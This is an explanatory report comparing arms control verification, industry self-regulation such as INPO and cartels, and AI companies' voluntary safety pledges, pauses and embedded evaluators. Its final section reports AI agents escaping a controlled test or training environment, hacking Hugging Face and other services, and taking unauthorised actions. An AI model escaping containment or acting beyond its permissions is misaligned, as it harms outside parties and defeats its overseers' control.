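Syria is the worst known case of cheating. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors soon found gaps in its declaration. Using environmental samples, munition fragments, witness accounts and flight records, investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine in several attacks after the country joined. In 2021, members imposed a mild penalty for these attacks on civilians by suspending Syria's voting rights.

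Evidence of who had carried out the chemical attacks in Syria was hard to act on because Russia protected the Syrian government. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN-OPCW team that assigned blame for such attacks, so OPCW members voted the following year to give their own organisation that job. Britain blamed Russia itself for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile. Russia denied responsibility. Inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed the weapons it declared, but finding a small amount that it kept is much harder.

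Any member of the convention can demand a "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site in another member state at short notice. No state did so for at least the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this to politics, since states tend not to use such powers against a suspected violator backed by a great power. The right to inspect anywhere is less of a deterrent if a state that wants to cheat can predict that nobody will use it.

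### How nuclear safeguards failed and improved

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a bargain between unequal parties. Five states could keep their nuclear weapons while promising to work towards disarmament. The rest agreed not to acquire any and received help with civilian nuclear technology. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* quotes an Argentine complaint that the bargain amounted to "the disarmament of the disarmed". The treaty now has about 190 members, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

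The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance with the bargain through safeguards, which work much like a financial audit. A state declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare the state's records with what they find. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

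An audit of declared material can miss work that a state keeps secret, as happened in Iraq during the 1980s. Iraq ran a secret uranium enrichment programme partly at Tuwaitha, a complex where IAEA inspectors regularly visited other buildings. One of its methods used large electromagnets, and few people were looking for it because the United States had given it up as too inefficient after the Second World War. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and inspectors gained far wider powers. In June that year, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away.

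The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which about 140 states have brought into force. States that accept it declare much more of their nuclear industry, including research and equipment manufacture, and give inspectors access to places without declared nuclear material. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and test for traces of uranium or plutonium. Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* includes one expert's view that this broader approach made inspections in Iran much more effective. But the protocol is voluntary, so a state that plans to cheat can decline it.

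Safeguards detected North Korea's cheating, but other governments failed to stop it from building a bomb. Samples taken in 1992 showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and American satellite pictures suggested that it was hiding nuclear waste. When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two suspect sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States delayed the crisis for several years. North Korea then expelled inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, fourteen years after the samples had exposed its false account.

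North Korea is the only country to have left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that no state has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. That is true only on a narrow reading, since North Korea probably made some of its bomb material while still a member. Even so, nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s.

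### Rivals inspecting each other, or a neutral agency?

INF and New START relied on inspectors from the rival states, while the chemical and nuclear treaties rely on international staff. A similar division appears in a database of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, built by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined the 99 compliance mechanisms it records in 33 treaties. The parties supplied the inspectors themselves in 95% of cases in two-country treaties, while international organisations supplied them in 47% of cases in treaties with more members.

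International inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and electronic seals, eight to nine times as often as national inspectors did. Inspectors from a rival state have strong reason to search thoroughly and can draw on their own government's secret intelligence. A neutral international agency can serve hundreds of states, and its findings are harder for governments to dismiss as propaganda, but it depends on its members for money, access and any action against a state that cheats.

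Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the thoroughness of the checks in 31 agreements from 0 to 100 in *Trust but Quantify*. They gave most weight to the number of inspection methods and the depth of access, and somewhat less to whether inspections were automatic and how many stages of a weapon's life they covered. START I, the 1991 forerunner of New START, scored highest at 59, followed by New START at 57 and INF at 54. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions.

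Germs can be as deadly as missiles, and Wan and colleagues think the gap between 54 and 19 comes from politics rather than a difference in danger. The two superpowers had similar arsenals, and each could insist on thorough checks of the other in return for accepting them itself. Wan and colleagues find that treaties with many members tend to have weaker verification, and often none, even when the weapons are equally dangerous. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), 40% of the regulated weapons in the database have no oversight.

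Tough inspections do not seem to deter states from joining treaties. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examined how many states sign a treaty but never ratify it, the step that makes it binding on them. Treaties with more verification methods had, if anything, slightly smaller gaps between signatures and ratifications. The paper attributes most failures to ratify to domestic politics, such as the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs in the US Senate.

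These results are useful mainly as a description of what negotiators have written, because the scores measure a treaty's text, not whether it worked. INF scores 54, although its inspectors left in 2001 and the treaty collapsed in a dispute over cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention scores 19, although it has no inspectors. The scores also depend on weights that the team chose. Teams of specialists and students produced the results during a two-day event in April 2026, and the centre's article introducing the database was still under review. The ratification result leaves out every treaty that governments refused to sign because they disliked the inspections, such as the proposed biological protocol of 2001.

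### Do treaties usually work?

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) examined what treaties in general have achieved. They searched 24,096 records, found 224 statistical evaluations of treaties with more than two members, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Since one study might measure trade and another child labour, they converted each result to a Z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate is from zero relative to its uncertainty.

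Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few seemed harmful. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give the example of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the review linked to more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit because they expect no penalty for ignoring them.

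Outside trade and finance, treaties worked better when they included enforcement measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Larger negotiating forums seemed to produce weaker results. Hoffman's own summary, published by Democracy Without Borders as *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, adds that effects measured at ratification were much smaller than at signing, and that entry into force had no effect.

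The finding on oversight is discouraging for anyone who hopes to build trust through inspections. But the review covered no two-country treaties, so it leaves out INF and New START, which had the most thorough checks. Each side could also enforce those treaties in a way their texts don't mention, by building more missiles if the other cheated. Trade treaties are similar, since a country can answer a broken promise on tariffs with tariffs of its own. Treaties that protect children lack this kind of enforcement, because a state can't usefully respond to a violation by mistreating its own children.

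Studies may also find no measurable effect because they are too few or too crude to detect one. The NPT's effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, is hard to measure. Thirteen statistical studies disagree about it, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether statistics can settle the matter at all. Almost every state has joined, so there are few outsiders to compare with members, and those few stayed out largely because they wanted the bomb. Robert Einhorn, a former American official quoted by Brookings, credits the treaty together with export controls, inspections and the threat of sanctions, but nobody has been able to separate their effects.

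The enforcement result has the same weakness as the compliance records discussed earlier, because governments may accept penalties mostly in treaties they already intend to keep. Poirier and Hoffman advise that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. That advice goes further than the evidence supports, and they themselves say the quality of the evidence must improve. The review gives good reason to doubt that a large UN treaty with no penalties would restrain anyone, but it offers little evidence about a verified deal between two rivals.

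### Did trust come before the treaties?

The superpowers had little trust in each other's good character. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed the INF Treaty four years later, repeating a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". Relations had already improved somewhat by then. Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and accepted foreign inspectors, whom Soviet leaders had refused for decades. This change in Soviet incentives made the treaty possible, and inspections then gave both sides a reason to rely on it.

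The two countries later came to trust each other more. They agreed on deeper cuts in START I, and within a few years the United States was paying to dismantle former Soviet missiles. It is hard to say how much of this came from good experience with inspectors and how much from the collapse of the Soviet Union, which would have changed the relationship anyway.

Whatever trust the inspectors built did not extend very far. American and Russian officers had been visiting each other's missile bases for three decades when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but that history did not keep New START's inspections going. Both governments still largely kept to the treaty's limits for years without inspectors. They seem to have relied on satellites and on the expectation that a new arms race would be expensive for both.

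The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can create trust which the other side hasn't earned. Western governments suspected that Soviet laboratories were developing germ weapons, but for years they did not know how large the programme was. Confidence in the safeguards of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fell after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and recovered only when inspectors gained new powers. In each case, the trust that proved justified came with or after the means of checking compliance.

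### Why missiles and fissile material could be checked

Long-range missiles are large, come from a few specialised factories, and need flight tests that other countries can track from far away. Before there were inspectors, the superpowers monitored each other through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence. They also signed treaties that made this monitoring easier. In the Alva Myrdal Centre's data, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and seven bans on concealment, all in treaties between two countries. Inspections did not threaten ordinary businesses, because missiles have few civilian uses.

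Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible, is easier to hide than a missile but hard to produce. Producing it requires enrichment plants or reactors, which usually occupy large sites and leave traces on surfaces for years. The same plants can supply power stations, but inspectors can weigh the material and measure how enriched it is. Plutonium is also physically the same in every country and decade, so a measurement that worked in 1975 still works.

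Biological weapons have almost none of these features. A laboratory can grow a small sample into a weapon with equipment that also makes vaccines, and it can destroy the evidence quickly. Chemical weapons are in between, because stockpiles big enough for a war are hard to hide but a few kilograms of nerve agent are easy to hide.

AI developers, like nuclear programmes, need scarce materials and large buildings, but finding the hardware does not reveal what its owner is doing with it. Inspectors would also have to keep revising what they look for, because AI changes much faster than older weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

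## When have competing firms and scientists kept agreements to restrain themselves?

Companies that agree to restrain themselves have fewer ways than governments to hold one another to the agreement. They have no spy satellites, and they usually can't sue over a voluntary promise. Chemical companies, nuclear utilities, price-fixing cartels and geneticists have all tried anyway, and some succeeded, though their results varied widely.

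### A chemical industry code without penalties

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain that the large companies could not repair their reputation alone, because most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who compared such codes across several industries, finds that they have emerged only in industries the public sees as unsafe or untrustworthy.

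Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up procedures but did not set targets for cutting emissions. A company could meet the duty to reduce waste by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress annually, its chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to comply.

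The programme might still have worked, because companies that lagged behind risked embarrassment at the executives' frequent meetings and could learn cheap ways to improve. But a company could also join to improve its reputation and then do very little. King and Lenox tested which effect was stronger, using the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996.

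They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction. The yearly change in that gap shows whether a company was improving faster than similar ones.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with, and on the main measure they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto the companies that had not joined.

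The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it provides little evidence about the founding members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study did not measure accidents, which had prompted the programme.

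Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems with codes of this kind. Companies with the worst records have the most to gain from a shared reputation, so they are keen to join (adverse selection). After joining, they can neglect the work if nobody checks (moral hazard). Companies that stay out of the code also benefit from the industry's better reputation, without taking on its obligations (free riding). Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already pointed to collective-action problems in Responsible Care.

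The association later tightened the programme. It responded to the research by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform. He concludes that effective programmes depend on outside pressure and impartial checks. The reforms supplied some of both, but data that end in 1996 can't show whether they reduced pollution.

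### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and the reactor partly melted. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the lesson had not reached Three Mile Island. The utilities then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

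INPO inspects each plant with teams of specialists, including staff from other utilities. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, an inspection lasted five to six weeks, and INPO visited each of the country's 66 sites every two years. It grades each site but does not publish the grades. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session each year in which INPO shows the utilities' chief executives a ranking of all their plants from best to worst. A poor grade also raises the premiums a utility pays to the utilities' jointly owned insurer.

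Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the best-known account of why executives took this seriously. Another accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country, so each company depended on the worst operator among them. Federal law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the operator's own insurance covers. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the utilities gave INPO the authority to press individual members because they recognised that any one company's actions affected them all.

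Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner did little in response. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the company that its senior management was at fault, and the president and chairman left in 1988. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They also report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO could not do this often, because plant managers would have stopped being frank with its inspectors if it had, but the possibility of a referral made its private advice hard to ignore.

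Rees regards INPO as a great success. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, partly credited INPO for a large fall in emergency reactor shutdowns. Nobody can measure INPO's contribution as King and Lenox measured Responsible Care's, because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Neither INPO nor the NRC noticed acid eating through the steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse until workers found the hole in 2002.

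Critics disagree about whether the system is too lax or too strict. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that campaigns against government failures, listed 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had still not made, and blamed the NRC. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, complains that INPO has become bloated and pursues safety without regard to cost, with dues about as large as a plant's liability insurance premium. Self-regulators are more often accused of demanding too little.

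The arrangement has lasted. INPO now monitors plants continuously between reviews and lets companies compare their performance with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO and the regulator still work together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

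Other industries would find it hard to copy. The oil spill commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, and its co-chairman Bill Reilly told Claims Journal that it would have to supplement strong federal regulation. Oil & Gas Journal noted that oil companies were more numerous and varied than nuclear utilities, had more secrets to protect from one another, and ran a greater risk of breaking competition law. Most utilities in 1979 had a regional monopoly, so they lost no customers by helping one another run their reactors better.

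### How cartels police a shared limit

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high, usually by limiting how much each one sells. Cartels harm customers, and many countries ban them, but their members face much the same problem as states with an arms treaty. No court will enforce the deal, and each member could earn more by secretly selling extra.

In theory, large cartels should be the most fragile. Suppose n equal firms share a profit of 1 a year. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one year, but then the cartel collapses and no firm earns anything. Staying loyal is worth (1/n) ÷ (1 − d), where d is again the weight a party gives to next year's payoff. Loyalty therefore pays only if d is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten.

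*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews economists' findings on real cartels. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many collapsed within a year and others lasted for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel went a century before its first breakdown. The number of members mattered less than theory predicts. In one set of American prosecutions, 52% of the cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of the larger ones. Large cartels usually had a trade association to organise them. These figures come mainly from cartels that were legal or that prosecutors caught, and the ones that stayed hidden may have been different.

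Members of successful cartels put a lot of effort into watching one another. The makers of citric acid, who fixed prices from 1991 to 1995, exchanged sales figures every month. A company that had sold more than its quota by the end of the year had to buy citric acid from one that had sold less. Some cartels sold everything through a single office, which left members little chance to cheat. Others sent their figures to Fides, a firm in Zurich, which added them up and returned only the totals. Members could then tell whether the group was producing too much, without seeing one another's accounts. This partly resolved the trade-off between checking and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe for weapons.

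They also found ways to deal with suspected breaches without ending the agreement. The Sugar Institute, an association of American refiners, let companies accused of cheating defend themselves. When a refiner did break the rules, the others generally ignored the violation or matched it. This response was much milder than the permanent retaliation in the repeated game described earlier, and it kept mistakes from destroying the agreement.

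Cheating rarely ended the cartels that economists have studied most closely. In Levenstein and Suslow's case studies of 19 industries, new competitors ended just over a third of the cartels, disagreements over the terms ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than one in ten. Studies with larger samples attribute more of the breakdowns to cheating, but they tend to count it together with disagreements. High prices attract new producers, and a cartel then has to admit them, drive them out or lose its market. A group of AI companies that slowed development would give outsiders a similar opportunity.

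Levenstein (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that international cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were much less likely to break up, while cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. This does not prove that retaliation is harmful, since the cartels with the worst cheating had the most to punish. How long a cartel lasted also depended on changes in how heavily its members discounted the future, which is consistent with the theory of repeated games, but not on market interest rates.

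### The geneticists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which could cause tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He dropped the idea after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and spread.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but no breach of the pause became known. Few laboratories could do the work at the time, and many of the people who ran them knew one another. Scientists also gain credit by publishing, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal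 it to get credit for the work.

The pause was also short. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where lawyers warned them that they could be liable for an accident. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The pause had delayed only some of the researchers' work, by roughly seven months, so the doubts of Downs and his co-authors about undemanding treaties apply here too.

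Compliance then depended largely on research funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar conclusions into detailed guidelines in 1976, and a university that ignored them could lose its grants. It emerged in 1977 that researchers in San Francisco had used a piece of bacterial DNA in their insulin work before the NIH had approved it. They said they had destroyed the material, and they had to explain themselves to a Senate committee. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the required approval.

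The guidelines did not legally bind private companies, although many followed them voluntarily. They also did not restrain the Soviet Union, whose secret biological weapons programme used the same techniques. Berg wrote in 2008 that such an agreement would now be harder to reach because so many scientists worked for companies with commercial interests to protect.

### Which conditions mattered most?

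| Arrangement | Members | What members could see of one another | What one member's misconduct could cost the rest | Outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care until the late 1990s | 130 to 160 companies in the study | Little beyond self-assessments | The industry's reputation | None behind the code |
| INPO | All US nuclear utilities | Inspection results and a yearly ranking | Reputation, closures and shared damages | The NRC |
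| Long-lived cartels | From two to several hundred | Sales and output | Profits | Usually none |
| Recombinant DNA pause | A small research community | Published experiments | Public trust and freedom to do research | Funders, mainly after the pause |

Shared losses can't be enough, since the chemical companies in Responsible Care had suffered together after Bhopal and still did not police one another. Some cartels lasted for decades without any outside authority, but their members earned money from restraint every year, whereas safety usually costs money at first. A small membership probably helped the geneticists, though the cartel evidence on size is mixed. In the arrangements that held, members could see much of what the others were doing, which is the clearest difference from Responsible Care. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since the cartels here include only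 those that left records.

The AI industry meets some of these conditions. Only a few companies build frontier models, but others are trying to catch up and could overtake a group that slowed down. Rivals can test each other's products once they are on sale, but they can't see the training runs. A disaster at one company could damage all of them, as Harack argues, but the same was true of chemical companies. Unlike the nuclear utilities, AI companies compete for the same customers, and competition law limits how much they can punish one another. No single regulator can inspect and shut down every leading developer, because the developers answer to different governments. Embedded evaluators could make companies' conduct more visible, as INPO's inspectors did for nuclear plants, but the utility that owned Peach Bottom ignored INPO's inspectors until the government closed the plant.

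## What have AI companies promised one another and the public, and have they kept it?

AI companies have made joint safety promises since 2023, and at first no regulator could punish them for breaking one. In July of that year, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to let people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish reports on each major new model's capabilities and limits. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

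These commitments did not limit what a company could build. Those about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best available at the time, and all the commitments would lapse once laws addressed the same issues.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to state what level of risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. But each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether a model's risks had reached it.

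### How well did they do what they promised?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero.

The scheme relies on what companies disclose, so a company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. A high score also doesn't guarantee safe conduct. OpenAI had the best score in 2025, and in July 2026 its models broke out of a controlled test and hacked other companies.

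*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. It scored the twelve published by then against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Earlier that year SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had given Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. All these scores are for written plans, so they don't show whether the companies followed them. The criteria were also stricter than anything the companies had agreed to in Seoul, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise.

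Some disputes about compliance were over definitions. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google said it was keeping them. The parties had never settled what counted as a release, which is the kind of problem Chayes and Chayes describe.

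### Promises to pause become conditional

In 2023 Anthropic had made a stronger promise on its own: to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors pressed ahead.

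His reasoning fits the assurance game. A conditional promise may be more believable than an unconditional one because a company has less reason to break it, but it is also much easier to keep. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, described a conditional slowdown pledge the company made in June as one "that never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse.

In June the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, still disagreed about who should act. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, and planned to help build systems to make a slowdown credible. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued in a report that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, had to determine the rules.

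The gap narrowed over the summer. In July, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic supported the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, treats the letter as a forerunner of OpenAI's later proposals. Employees can't commit their employers, but Amodei used the letter's phrase in September and Altman agreed with him. Amodei said that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators would confirm that they had, but that pacing did not mean halting training.

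On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accepted internal controls and, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That is more than the companies offered in 2023. But a company could keep this promise with either a short annual review or a permanent team inside its offices, and the two would give its rivals very different amounts of evidence.

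### What stopped during the pauses

The July 2026 incident led to the first pauses that leading developers have publicly reported. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

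*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions.

On 7 August, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model into more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, OpenAI's own figures show, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If Astra-class models had been using about 23% of OpenAI's computing beforehand, the total would have stayed the same.

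Moving chips to other work may still reduce the danger if the restricted model is the dangerous one, but it is less reassuring to a rival that wants to know whether OpenAI has slowed down overall. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

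OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. This time the company stopped training and testing its most capable models, and it later said it had done so "at a real competitive cost". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies followed comparable standards. A company in that position can't tell whether its competitors are also slowing down or gaining an advantage from its pause.

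All these pauses followed a company's own incidents or worrying test results, so each company had reasons to stop regardless of what its rivals did. The pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt its most valuable work for a few weeks and survive, but not that any developer would do so because it had promised a rival.

### METR inside Anthropic

Amodei's September pledge was more specific than earlier ones. Anthropic would give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them.

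Anthropic began to do this within about five weeks. On 15 October it announced access for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how it designs its models. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains. Anthropic is especially cautious about model design because evaluators may also work for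 other companies. To limit leaks, even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees.

Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system in which METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the bottom tier and can publish without approval. Organisations in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, which works on biological threats, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

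METR had already criticised Anthropic in May 2026, when it published a review of part of the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey about its model use, but METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording and noted that accurate answers to such questions are generally hard to get. It also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI research.

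According to Tech Trenches, METR's embedded team reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central point, though they no longer have to rely only on Anthropic's.

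Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said they would struggle to keep up with all the internal reviews, test results and training records. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of them. He called the arrangement a pilot. Bank examiners also have a regulator's legal powers behind them, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, which Anthropic could presumably withdraw.

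It is less clear how far OpenAI has carried out the same pledge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the companies with giving evaluators access, but thinks it falls short of the employee-like access they promised. He partly blames trade secrets, which even a well-meaning company wants to protect. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off for weapons inspections therefore also applies to companies that have volunteered for inspection.

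### Can anyone confirm a delay?

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted the time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

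Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry, since leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, it would give up nearly half its lead. But how much the delay would set it back depends on what it did with its researchers and chips in the meantime. It could use them to improve existing models or prepare a better training run for January.

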